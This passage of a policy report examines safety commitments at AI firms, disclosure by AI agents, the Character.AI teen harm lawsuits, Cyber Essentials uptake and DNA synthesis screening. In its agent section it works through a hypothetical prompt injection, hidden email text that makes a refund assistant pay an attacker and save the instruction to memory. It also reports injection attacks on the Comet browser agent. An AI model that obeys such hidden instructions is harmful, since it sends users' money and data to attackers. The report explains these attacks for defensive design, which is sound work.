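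Stelling and colleagues then added up the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of these top-scoring provisions would score 54%, three times the median. The wording is already public and copying it costs almost nothing, so the cost of drafting cannot explain the low scores. A likelier reason is that each firm commitment obliges the company to act later, such as by undergoing an audit or delaying a release, and may increase its legal exposure if it falls short.

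Companies can also break the promises they publish. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a document much like a system card), although its policy had committed it to sharing evaluation results. In the terms used earlier, a published policy shows adoption but does not establish substantive compliance.

A policy also needs regular revision. Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since September 2023. A large laboratory can employ people to revise a policy that often, but at a startup someone who is already building the product would have to do it.

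The largest companies help each other with this kind of work. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) graded sixteen companies on an earlier set of promises to the American government. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical reports partly to help companies keep such promises, got the six highest scores, all at least 66%. Shared guidance may have improved their conduct, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of wealth or signing early, because the members are also among the richest of the sixteen and all six signed in the first round, when signatories generally scored better.

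Smaller developers can use METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a free template for companies whose models are less capable than the best available. The developer first runs its model on cheap benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Some test general abilities, such as mathematics and programming, and others test skills more closely related to a hazard, such as troubleshooting laboratory protocols or finding flaws in software. If the model scores below every limit and the developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data, the developer can treat it under the template as safe to release with respect to catastrophic risks.

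If a model fails any of these conditions, its developer moves into a much more expensive tier. It must then run deeper evaluations at least every six months, and again whenever it trains a model with four times as much effective computing power. It also needs an outside organisation to review the results and audit its compliance every year. The template saves the developer the cost of designing a policy, but the developer must pay for the evaluations, reviews and audits itself.

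The template also sets its limits relative to the best models of early 2024. Models have improved so much since then that a small developer adapting a good open model may well exceed those limits immediately. METR could raise the limits to keep more companies in the lower-cost tier, but that tier would then include models with more dangerous skills. METR describes the template as illustrative and does not recommend it as it stands.

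### What an application developer inherits

Most AI startups don't train frontier models, so they have little reason to write a frontier safety policy. They build on another company's model, and more and more of them build AI agents, programs that use a model to take actions such as browsing websites, editing files or sending messages. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, looking for 45 details about each.

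Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, including guardrails, internal evaluations, outside testing and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields across the 30 agents (56%). A blank under "known incidents" may mean that nothing has gone wrong. But even if that field is blank for all 22 agents without a reported incident or security concern, excluding it leaves 113 blanks out of 210 (54%).

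Nearly all the agents run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Only four products had a system card about the agent itself as well as the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from the companies that train those models. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer says that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying model.

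A hypothetical startup sells small shops an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. Its model supplier provides a model trained to refuse some harmful requests, any filters that run on the supplier's servers, and a system card describing the supplier's tests. This isn't enough, because the supplier has never tested the refund system.

One day a customer sends an email with an instruction in invisible text to refund the last fifty orders to a new account. This is a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. The supplier may have trained the model to resist such attacks, but no such training is perfect. If the model obeys, the damage depends on how the startup designed three parts of the product:

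- Its tools determine what the assistant can do. A refund tool that only returns money to the original card would defeat this attack.
- Its memory determines what it keeps. If it saves the hidden instruction as a note about how the shop handles refunds, it may obey the attacker again the next day.
- Its permissions determine what it may do alone. The shop might have to approve any refund above $100, or any batch of more than five.

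The startup has to test all three because nobody else knows how it put them together. It also has to test combinations of tools. Reading a customer's private messages and sending an email may each be safe, but an agent that does both can leak the messages. Ten tools make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so the cost of this testing grows as the product adds tools, however small the company is.

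Much of an agent's safety can lie outside the model, as with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default it can read files, but it must ask before it changes them or runs a command. It can write only in the folder where the user started it and that folder's subfolders. Another company that builds on the same Claude model does not automatically get these restrictions and would have to build and test its own.

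Perplexity, a well-funded AI startup, gives its browser agent Comet far more freedom. Once a user sets a task, Comet works without asking for approval. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet and no outside testing, although Perplexity has published research on defending against prompt injection. In 2025, security researchers discovered that a malicious web page could make Comet follow hidden commands. Other attacks extracted data from services the user had connected to it.

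Customers sometimes have to do part of the safety work. HubSpot, which makes business software, lets customers build their own agents and decide when those agents need approval. HubSpot protects the model with Purple Llama, a free set of safety tools from Meta, so shared safety tools are already used in real products. It also had a security company try to break into its system but has not published the method or results, so customers have little information for deciding whether to turn off an approval step.

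The safeguards a developer inherits from its model supplier can also change. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between models from different suppliers, and each model may react differently to the same hidden instruction. An application developer has to repeat its tests after switching suppliers, as FoloToy did, and after any major update from its current supplier. A shared set of prompt injections would make retesting cheaper, but the developer would still have to check what its own tools did in response.

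### Whether small developers disclose less

Staufer and colleagues do not break down their results by developer size, but OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft reported most thoroughly. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Moonshot AI, a Chinese model developer, and Manus, an agent from the young company Butterfly Effect, had information in only one field each.

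Company size does not explain the whole pattern. Agents for businesses had 66% of their safety fields blank, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Thirteen of the 30 agents are for businesses, and according to the list on the AI Agent Index website, seven of these come from Google, HubSpot, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. These companies could easily pay for an evaluation and publish it.

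Developers do publish evidence that their customers ask for. Of the 30 agents, 25 had documented compliance with general business standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover how a company protects information. Corporate buyers often require these before they sign a contract. Only 15 of the agents referred to any AI safety framework. This fits the earlier evidence that firms put more effort into what customers visibly want. But a shop owner couldn't learn from SOC 2 or ISO 27001 compliance whether an assistant obeys instructions hidden in an email.

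The definition of a safety framework also affects the count. Of the five Chinese companies in the Index, only Z.ai had published one. Yet METR lists Z.ai, under its other name, Zhipu AI, among the signatories that never published a frontier safety policy. The Index counts any company-wide safety document, whereas METR looks for a policy on severe risks.

The Index is a poor guide to ordinary startups. To qualify, an agent needed either heavy public interest or a prominent developer, for example one worth at least $1 billion. The Index also excludes agents made for a single field, such as legal analysis, a kind many startups build. Staufer and colleagues warn that smaller developers may behave differently.

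A blank field doesn't prove that a company did no testing. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and ran no tests themselves. They invited every company to correct its entry, but only 23% had replied before publication, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A customer can't tell whether a company kept quiet because it had nothing to report or because it feared that competitors, attackers or lawyers would use an honest account of its failures.

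### Character.AI and the timing of safeguards

Documents of this kind reveal little about when or why a company adds a safeguard. Character.AI's history is better evidence. Former Google engineers founded the company in 2021, and its app lets people chat with fictional characters. Families later sued, claiming that its chatbots had encouraged emotional dependence, self-harm or violent thoughts, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*.

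AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certificates, is the source for the dates of the first death, the lawsuit over it, the ruling and the settlement notice. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (2026) describes the Senate hearing.

| Date | Event | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Character.AI opens its app to the public | Date of launch |
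| March 2023 | The company announces $150 million in funding, at a valuation of $1 billion | It had money early on |
| 28 February 2024 | Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, dies by suicide | The death, but not its cause |
| August 2024 | The founders return to Google as part of a licensing deal | A close link with a rich company |
| 22 October 2024 | Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sues | An allegation |
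| May 2025 | A judge refuses to dismiss key parts of her case | The case may continue; no finding of fault |
| September 2025 | Parents testify at a Senate hearing | Their accounts, without a ruling on them |
| 29 October 2025 | The company says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s | A promised safeguard |
| 25 November 2025 | Its deadline for doing so | The date the restriction was due |
| 7 January 2026 | Lawyers give notice of a settlement | An agreement in principle, on undisclosed terms |

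Character.AI had taken some steps before October 2025. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the company announced safety features for teenagers, including parental controls, after a series of cases. It later went much further, limiting teenagers to two hours of open-ended chat a day, reducing this to zero over the following weeks and introducing age checks.

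No court has found that Character.AI's chatbots caused a death. The settlement covers cases in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, but parties settle lawsuits for many reasons, including the cost of a trial. JURIST also mentions a 15-year-old who used the app before she carried out a school shooting in Wisconsin in December 2024, though this does not show that the app contributed to the attack.

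It is also unclear how well the new restrictions work. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the decision, but that it raised questions about how the company would verify ages. The Kentucky Attorney General has also sued the company, alleging that it lacks parental controls and adequate filters, and that under-18s can still use other parts of the app, such as a feature called Stories. The allegation about parental controls appears to conflict with the company's announcement.

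Lack of money does not explain the delay well. Character.AI had raised $150 million almost a year before Setzer died. The hypothetical $200,000 safety bill used earlier would have been about 0.13% of that, though this is only a rough comparison because age checks and moderation for a popular app cost far more. When the company decided to end open-ended chat for minors, it gave itself 27 days. It may have prepared privately for longer, but if it could remove the feature in a month, it probably did not need years to save the money to do so.

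The safeguard may also have slowed the app's growth, because it meant turning away some of the most enthusiastic users. A company that depends on growth has a strong reason to delay such a step, however much money it has. This is closer to the problem of speed and competition than to the struggle for survival that people at small businesses described in interviews.

Outside pressure fits the dates better. The company announced the restriction just over a year after Garcia sued, five months after the judge let her case continue and the month after the Senate hearing. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, linked the decision to lawsuits and pressure from regulators, and Fortune (2026) observed that the changes might also protect the company from further legal action. But the order of events cannot prove why the company acted, and there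 is no similar company without lawsuits to compare it with. Its internal messages would be better evidence, but a settlement makes them less likely to become public.

Google's presence in the lawsuits may also have mattered. Shavell suggested holding a wealthier party liable, which would give victims someone who can pay, and the families sued Google, one of the richest companies in the world, alongside the startup. However, a lawsuit comes only after someone has been harmed. Nearly 21 months passed between the first death in the table and the deadline for ending open-ended chat.

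FoloToy faced pressure much sooner than Character.AI, because OpenAI could cut off FoloToy's access to its model after a single report from a consumer group. Character.AI trained its own models, so no supplier could do the same.

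## Cyber Essentials: a low-cost security baseline in Britain

Britain has had a baseline standard for computer security, called Cyber Essentials, since June 2014. It sets out the same five protections for organisations of every size to put in place. A baseline standard reaches many companies before something goes wrong, whereas suppliers and courts put pressure on one company at a time, usually afterwards.

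The idea for Cyber Essentials came from investigations of attacks on several large organisations, according to *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a 2024 post by Anne W on the website of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The attackers were capable but used ordinary techniques, and one or more of five controls would have stopped them from getting further.

### How a firm gets its certificate

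The five controls are:

- Firewalls filter traffic between the internet and the firm's computers, so that outsiders reach only the services the firm means to expose.
- Secure configuration means setting up computers to do only what the firm needs, with as few weak points as possible.
- User access control gives accounts only to authorised people, and gives each person only the access their job requires.
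- Malware protection stops known malicious software and untrusted programs from running.
- Security update management means installing the available fixes for known flaws.

A firm opens an online account with IASME, the company that runs the scheme, or with one of more than 340 licensed certification bodies. It pays a fee, answers a questionnaire about the five controls, has a board member sign the answers and sends in supporting documents. If the assessor accepts them, the firm receives a certificate that lasts a year, after which it must apply again.

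A firm can go on to Cyber Essentials Plus, which covers the same five controls but adds an independent test of a sample of its systems. The standard certificate is evidence of adoption, since the firm describes its own practice. Plus also gives some evidence of substantive compliance. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, gives the example of Marl International, a maker of LED lighting. In its self-assessment, Marl estimated that it already met about 90% of the requirements. The outside assessment for Plus found faults, which Marl then fixed.

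Organisations have two incentives to get certified. A British organisation with a turnover below £20 million can opt in to £25,000 of cyber insurance at no extra charge if its certificate covers the whole organisation. Suppliers also need a certificate for central government contracts that involve personal information or certain IT products and services.

Firms can also get free help before they apply. *Government urges businesses to adopt Cyber Essentials* (2026) lists an online tool that identifies gaps, a 30-minute talk with an approved adviser and a preview of the questions.

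### How uptake varies with size

The government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) publishes quarterly counts of certificates in *Cyber Essentials management information* (2024). CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), a compilation by a security vendor in London, reprints the government's tables and compares them with official estimates of the number of private businesses with employees. These are the figures for July 2025 to June 2026:

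| Size of firm | Certificates | Of which Plus | Private employers | Certificates per 100 employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (under 10 staff) | 16,555 | 4,555 | 1,150,875 | 1.44 |
| Small (10–49) | 16,237 | 4,801 | 220,085 | 7.38 |
| Medium (50–249) | 9,151 | 3,679 | 38,435 | 23.8 |
| Large (250 or more) | 4,302 | 2,150 | 8,335 | 51.6 |
| All | 46,245 | 15,185 | 1,417,730 | 3.26 |

The last column, which CyberSmart calls "uptake", is based on certificates rather than firms. A large company may hold several certificates for different networks. Charities, schools and public bodies also hold certificates, but the count of employers excludes them. In Pye Tait's survey, 453 of 532 current holders (85%) were private businesses. If that share held for all certificates, the overall rate would be about 2.8 per 100 employers.

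A separate survey supports the pattern but not the exact figures. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 5% of businesses said they adhered to Cyber Essentials, with rates of 12% among small firms and 35% among large ones. The figure for large firms may be lower than CyberSmart's partly because a survey counts each company once. The survey also reached only 155 large businesses, so its estimate could easily be off by seven percentage points either way.

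The survey is even less reliable on change over time. Its figure for small firms rose from 5% to 12% in a year, while the number of certificates issued to them rose by only about a fifth. Some respondents may not have known what their firm held. Interviewers spoke to the person most responsible for cyber security, yet 18% of businesses could not say whether they followed Cyber Essentials or the ISO 27001 standard. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* recommends that DSIT state its margins of error more plainly.

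Certification is growing faster among micro firms than among large ones, but from a far lower base. Over the two years to June 2026, the rate for micro firms rose from 0.99 to 1.44 certificates per 100 employers, or about 21% a year. The rate for large firms rose from 40.4 to 51.6, or about 13% a year, so the gap widened from about 39 certificates per 100 employers to about 50. If the micro rate kept growing at the same pace, it would take another 15 years to reach today's rate for medium firms.

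Most firms that join seem to stay. In April to June 2026, the scheme issued 8,455 renewals, compared with 9,967 certificates of all kinds in the same quarter a year earlier, which implies a renewal rate of 85%. CyberSmart's figures for earlier quarters range from 86% to 90%, though the data does not track individual firms. Of the 74 former holders in Pye Tait's survey, 53% had left after one year.

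### Why the smallest firms take it up least

Many small firms have never heard of the scheme. The next table combines DSIT's awareness figures with the certificate rates above and Pye Tait's estimates of the average total cost of certification.

| Size of firm | Had heard of the scheme | Certificates per 100 employers | Certificates per 100 employers aware of it | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
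| Micro | 14% | 1.44 | 10 | £1,894 |
| Small | 25% | 7.38 | 30 | £4,741 |
| Medium | 56% | 23.8 | 43 | £6,267 |
| Large | 64% | 51.6 | 81 | £31,459 |

Awareness explains only part of the gap. If micro firms were as likely as large firms to know about the scheme, and those that newly learned of it certified at the same rate as micro firms that already know of it, the certification rate among micro firms would rise from 1.44 to about 6.6 per 100. That is still below the current rate for small firms. The estimate may also overstate what publicity could achieve, because some firms first hear of Cyber Essentials when a customer asks for it.

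Interest in Cyber Essentials does not always lead to a certificate. Pye Tait surveyed 516 organisations that had never been certified. Only 32 of the micro firms among them had heard of the scheme, but 63% of those 32 had considered joining.

Staff time is another obstacle. According to the *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation*, the owner or manager usually handles certification in micro firms, whereas larger organisations more often give the job to an in-house specialist. The owner may have little technical knowledge. One told DSIT's interviewers about asking the grandchildren for recommendations, but they went "too deep". Large firms may instead have to replace old equipment across a wide network. A large manufacturer told DSIT that its machines relied on software too old to comply.

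For micro firms, the cost is low in total but high per employee. At the averages in the table, even a micro firm with nine staff, the maximum, pays £210 per employee, compared with £126 at a firm with 250 staff and £31 at one with 1,000. In the earlier cost formula, the free tools reduce the common cost C, but each firm must still pay for changes to its own computers.

A micro firm may also doubt that it will recover what it spends on Cyber Essentials. In DSIT's survey, 42% of micro businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year. But the median business put the cost of its most disruptive incident at £0, and only about one in twenty micro and small firms put it at £4,000 or more. DSIT warns that a survey of this size cannot fully capture rare, very expensive incidents. The figures also exclude losses to customers whose data a firm exposes. Shavell's argument implies that a firm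 has less reason to count those losses.

A contract can change this calculation, because a firm that might lose £4,000 to an attack could lose far more by failing to qualify for a sale. Pye Tait asked 604 current and former holders for their single main reason for first getting certified:

| Main reason | All | Micro firms |
|---|---|---|
| A contract required it | 35% | 35% |
| To reassure customers about IT security | 19% | 21% |
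| A customer required it | 17% | 18% |
| To improve security | 16% | 9% |

More than half of the micro firms were responding to a requirement, and fewer than one in ten were mainly trying to improve their security. Pye Tait's summary attributes the 35% to government contracts, although the answer those respondents chose mentioned a contract without specifying that it was with the government.

Application records suggest that private buyers now prompt at least as many certifications as the government does. In the year to June 2026, 12.4% of certificates followed a requirement in a commercial contract, and 11.5% followed a requirement in a government contract. Two years earlier, government contracts accounted for slightly more certificates than commercial ones.

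Applicants cited outside requirements less often in the records than in the survey. Only 29% cited any, including those from regulators and insurers. One reason may be that the records include renewals, while the survey asked about the first certificate. The answer "required by a customer" also appears to have been removed from the form in 2024. The most common reason is now to give customers confidence, at 40%, though CyberSmart notes that this answer may hide the same pressure.

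DSIT found that only 3% of businesses require their suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, though 26% of large businesses do, up from 10% a year earlier. Among the certified micro firms in Pye Tait's survey, an average of 36% of the past year's contracts required the certificate, compared with 33% among large firms. Very small firms that sell to demanding buyers therefore seem to face the requirement about as often as large firms do.

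Most micro firms may have no such buyers. A café doesn't have them, and neither would a company like FoloToy, which sells to families. A certificate for AI products would probably also spread first among startups that sell to large companies or to the state.

The effect of the government's contract rule on uptake is harder to establish because the rule came in soon after the scheme began, leaving no long period without it for comparison. The Cyber Resilience Pledge, a new commitment for large organisations, may provide a stronger test. Signatories promise to require Cyber Essentials from suppliers where the risk warrants it. If certification then rises faster among their suppliers than among similar firms, the requirement is a likely cause.

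### What certified firms changed

In Pye Tait's survey, 82% of current and former certificate holders were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats, and 76% had taken further steps beyond the five controls. But the holders also indicated that they would have largely put the controls in place without certification. Their average ratings of how fully they would have done so for each control ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 on a scale from 1 to 10.

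People may overestimate what they would have done without Cyber Essentials. Even a firm with most of the protections in place can learn from a checklist. One large business discovered 500 to 600 machines at the end of their working life that nobody would otherwise have been monitoring. A very small non-governmental organisation decided to install fixes within two days, well inside the scheme's deadline. However, four of the 33 organisations that Pye Tait interviewed said the scheme had not made them take security more seriously, and one complaint was that it was a "tick-box" exercise for winning contracts.

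Certified organisations may also have poor security habits. A practitioner quoted in ITPro's *What businesses need to know about the update to Cyber Essentials* says that many still handle updates and administrators' access informally. Some businesses also have the controls without reporting that they follow the scheme. In all, 24% of businesses told DSIT that they had controls in all five areas, nearly five times the share that said they adhered to Cyber Essentials.

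Comparisons of certified and uncertified firms are open to selection bias, because the two groups may have differed before certification. Pye Tait found that certified organisations were more worried about being attacked, scoring 5.8 out of 10 compared with 3.7 for uncertified ones, and interpreted this as a sign of greater awareness.

However, different kinds of people answered the two surveys. IT or security specialists made up 43% of respondents among current holders but only 8% among the uncertified, while administrative staff made up 4% and 55% respectively. A third of current holders worked in information and communication, compared with 6% of the uncertified. IT specialists at technology firms might well worry more about attacks than administrators at other businesses, whether or not their firm is certified.

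Pye Tait's sampling method adds to the problem. Certification bodies passed the survey on to their own customers, and nobody knows how many received it. For the uncertified group, callers contacted 8,845 organisations to get 491 responses. Some of those that declined did not feel confident talking about cyber security, so the least prepared firms may be missing from the sample.

### Tests of the five controls

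Researchers have also tested the controls independently of who chooses to adopt them. Pye Tait summarises two studies by Such and colleagues. The 2015 study examined 200 flaws that an attacker could exploit over the internet. The controls dealt with 99% of them, and without the controls none were dealt with.

In *Basic Cyber Hygiene: Does It Work?* (2019), Such and colleagues looked at 20 small and medium-sized firms in four sectors and found 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one of them. The Cyber Essentials controls fully dealt with 69% of these, partly dealt with 29% and did nothing about two (1.5%). Pye Tait's conclusions mistakenly attribute the 99% figure to this study. The 69% figure is more useful to a small business because it concerns flaws that applied to real firms of that kind.

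Neither figure measures the share of attacks that the controls would stop. These tests count each flaw once, whether criminals exploit it every day or never, and a control works only while the firm maintains it.

Many attacks rely on deceiving people rather than on a technical flaw. DSIT found that 38% of businesses had experienced phishing, in which an attacker sends a message to trick someone into giving away a password or money. Only 3% had been victims of a cyber crime other than phishing. Access controls and malware protection can limit the damage after an employee opens a malicious attachment, but a firewall cannot stop an employee from believing a false invoice.

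### The claim of 92% fewer insurance claims

Insurance claims appear to offer direct evidence of whether Cyber Essentials reduces harm. In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a government minister said the scheme's benefits could now be proved because organisations with Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. Anne W traces the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. She does not give the number of firms or claims behind it, or describe the uncertified firms in the comparison. An earlier figure, based on claims from 2022, was 80%. According to Pye Tait, it compared certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy.

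The wording also varies. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* attributes the 92% to organisations with the "controls in place", a larger group than those with certificates. If the insurer compared certificate holders with everyone else, some of the firms without certificates had the controls too, which would make the controls look less effective than they are.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit in other ways too. Certified firms get the insurance free by opting in, whereas uncertified firms with the same policy presumably had to buy it, and firms that expect trouble have more reason to buy. A firm that gets a policy free may also forget about it, or claim on a larger policy it already holds. Either way, the insurer receives fewer claims even if the firm has suffered just as many attacks. Some of the firms Pye Tait interviewed had higher cover elsewhere.

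The high scores for what firms would have done anyway suggest that careful firms may also be more likely to certify. To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose that 1% of careful firms and 5% of careless firms make a claim each year, whether or not they are certified.

| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Total claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 certified firms | 900, making 9 claims | 100, making 5 claims | 14 |
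| 1,000 uncertified firms | 400, making 4 claims | 600, making 30 claims | 34 |

The certified firms make 59% fewer claims, even though the certificate had no effect. If they also report only half their losses to this insurer, their claims fall to 7, or 79% fewer.

Differences in how careful firms are would less easily explain a 92% gap on their own. Even if every certified firm were careful and every uncertified one careless, the careless firms would have to claim 12.5 times as often as the careful ones. In the example, the controls would have to prevent about 60% of the remaining 7 claims to reach 92%. The published figure is therefore compatible with a large real benefit, but also with one much smaller than 92%.

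Selection can also hide a benefit. In DSIT's survey, 69% of large businesses had noticed a breach or attack, compared with 42% of micro businesses. Because large firms are also more likely to get certified, a simple comparison across the economy could make certification look harmful. The £20 million turnover limit on the free insurance reduces this problem but does not remove it, because firms below the limit still vary greatly in size.

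The insurance data and the tests by Such and colleagues make it likely that the controls prevent some harm. To find out how much, the government could offer free certification to randomly chosen small firms, give them and a group without the offer the same insurance, and compare the claims. If 1% of firms normally claim each year, about 1,000 firms in each group would probably be enough to detect a fall of 92%, and about 4,700 to detect a fall of half. The groups would need to be larger if many firms declined the offer. At Pye Tait's average cost for a micro firm, certifying 4,700 firms would cost about £8.9 million, excluding insurance. That is about a tenth of the £90 million for cyber resilience that DSIT (2026) describes in its May newsletter, much of it for small and medium-sized businesses.

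## DNA synthesis screening: free tools for small suppliers

Screening orders for synthetic DNA mostly protects strangers, so a supplier gains less from it than a firm gains from following Cyber Essentials, which mostly protects the firm itself. The DNA industry has had a written baseline since 2009, and free software now does part of the screening. If cheap shared tools were enough to spread a safety practice to small firms, screening should have spread to small DNA suppliers.

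DNA suppliers make physical DNA from genetic sequences that customers send as strings of letters. Researchers use this DNA to develop vaccines, gene therapies and better crops. But some sequences come from dangerous viruses or code for toxins, so a supplier that fills every order could give someone the material for a biological weapon.

### Why suppliers check both the sequence and the customer

Screening has two parts. Software compares the order with a database of known pathogens and toxins, and staff check who is ordering. Neither check is enough alone. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention built a synthetic version of the Ebola virus to test whether treatments worked, according to the Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Any good database would flag that sequence, but the agency had a good reason to want it. Gammack, a supplier whose own company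 screens orders, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that when software flags an order, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

Synthetic DNA has become far cheaper. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives the example of a set of DNA that cost researchers $300,000 in 2002 and would cost less than $1,000 today. Checking a customer does not get cheaper along with the DNA. Staff may have to look up the customer's publications, confirm an affiliation and search sanctions lists. The institute cites a study in which these checks cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate.

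The first two prices in the table are the ends of the think tank's range for a typical gene order. The third is hypothetical and shows what would happen if the cheapest orders halved in price.

| Price of the order | Human check, as a share of the price | AI-assisted check, as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| $210 | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| $70 | 20% | 1.7% |
| $35 | 40% | 3.4% |

These shares apply to a customer's first order. A supplier that checks a laboratory once and then fills ten $70 orders for it spends only 2% of that income on the human check. A supplier with many one-off customers cannot spread the cost this way. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that competitors that screen little or not at all can charge less and deliver faster.

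Shavell's argument about firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause applies especially strongly here, because no supplier could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Victims might not even know which supplier to sue, since misused DNA is hard to trace to its maker without good records. Suppliers may also see little risk in skipping the checks, because nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

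### The consortium's voluntary protocol

A group of leading suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Members must follow its Harmonized Screening Protocol, which requires them to check customers and compare orders with a shared database of regulated pathogens. The protocol also sets expectations for how close a match should be before staff investigate, when they should refer a case and what records they should keep.

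The Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* (April 2024 or earlier) estimated that the members made up roughly 80% of the industry. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) more cautiously described them as a majority of the global market. At that time, no country legally required suppliers to screen.

Small companies can join the consortium, which includes startups as well as multinationals. But Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, say that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened while smaller ones remained inconsistent. Many of the suppliers outside the consortium are in Asia, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America. The Geneva-based International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) interviewed researchers in 15 African countries, who reported little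 or no screening by their suppliers. Zakaria and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to missing policies, cost and unclear rules, and seldom to opposition to screening.

Gammack calls the protocol useful but "largely an honor system", because the companies agreed on how to behave and then asked one another to comply. Askell and colleagues saw the same weakness in the chemical industry's voluntary programme, which had no regulator behind it.

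### What the free software leaves to pay for

IBBIS makes the Common Mechanism, a free and open-source program that compares DNA orders with sequences of concern. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists it among screening tools for suppliers. Suppliers run it on their own systems, so they don't have to send a customer's confidential design to another company. IBBIS developed it with experts from four continents and hosts it in Switzerland, partly so that suppliers would not associate it with any one government.

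SecureDNA, another Swiss organisation, offers a second free tool. According to the Institute for Progress, it can check even short sequences with few false alarms. False alarms burden a small supplier because a person has to look into each one. If software flags 2% of a supplier's 5,000 yearly orders and a biologist spends an hour on each flagged order, the review takes 100 hours a year.

The free tools remove most of the common cost C in the first section's cost formula, because a supplier no longer has to build its own software and database. The Institute for Progress concludes that no supplier in 2026 can credibly claim that checking sequences is too expensive. But the specific cost L remains. Someone who knows enough biology to understand a flagged sequence still has to review it, and someone has to check the customer. The supplier also bears the cost of orders it delays or turns down.

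Suppliers could share some of this work too. A researcher who buys from three companies has to pass three separate checks. With a common credential, the researcher would prove their legitimacy once and show the result to each supplier. At the prices above, doing one human check instead of three would save about $28. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) propose something similar for laboratories already registered with the American government to work with dangerous pathogens. The government would share its list securely with approved screening organisations, and researchers at those laboratories could skip later checks. So an industry can partly decide which costs its companies share and which each company bears alone.

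Even with a common credential, suppliers would still have to decide which sequences to flag, and they use different databases. A supplier may lose honest customers if it flags too much, or face penalties under a later law if it flags too little. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary group of suppliers, toolmakers, officials and scientists, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences to try to settle which ones to flag. Customer checks are at least as hard to standardise. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) puts them first among the practical problems policymakers had yet to solve.

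### How many suppliers screen

IBBIS also maintains the Global DNA Synthesis Map, which shows where suppliers are, how they screen and which policies apply to them. According to Zakaria and colleagues, only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers (less than 10%) have screening that an outsider can identify from public information.

The true share is probably higher, because some companies may screen without advertising it. The total also includes resellers and makers of machines that produce DNA inside a laboratory, according to a copy of the map's introduction on Longterm Wiki. The Institute for Progress counts only about 200 companies that sell gene-length DNA. If all 69 were among them, they would make up about a third.

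A small share of companies can hold a large share of the market. If the 69 companies held 80% of sales, each would sell, on average, about 37 times as much as each of the others. Experts cited by Hovde and colleagues estimate that about 20% of orders still go unscreened, which also suggests that most of the screening gap is among small suppliers.

It is hard to tell whether the free tools have narrowed this gap, because the map is the first to show screening practices worldwide and there is no earlier worldwide count to compare it with. The number of suppliers using each tool would be only partial evidence, since some may have screened already and switched to free software to save money. A better test would follow suppliers that did not screen before the tools came out, in countries whose rules stayed the same.

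The available evidence suggests that free software is not enough to get suppliers to screen. Zakaria and colleagues observe that places without a policy on DNA screening also tend to lack suppliers that screen, even where a commercial industry exists and the tools are easy to obtain. A supplier there gets no recognition for screening and has no clear authority to call about a suspicious order. Two of the paper's four authors work at IBBIS and SecureDNA. They have an incentive to praise their own tools, so their doubts about what the tools can achieve carry some weight, but both organisations would also benefit from the policies the paper recommends.

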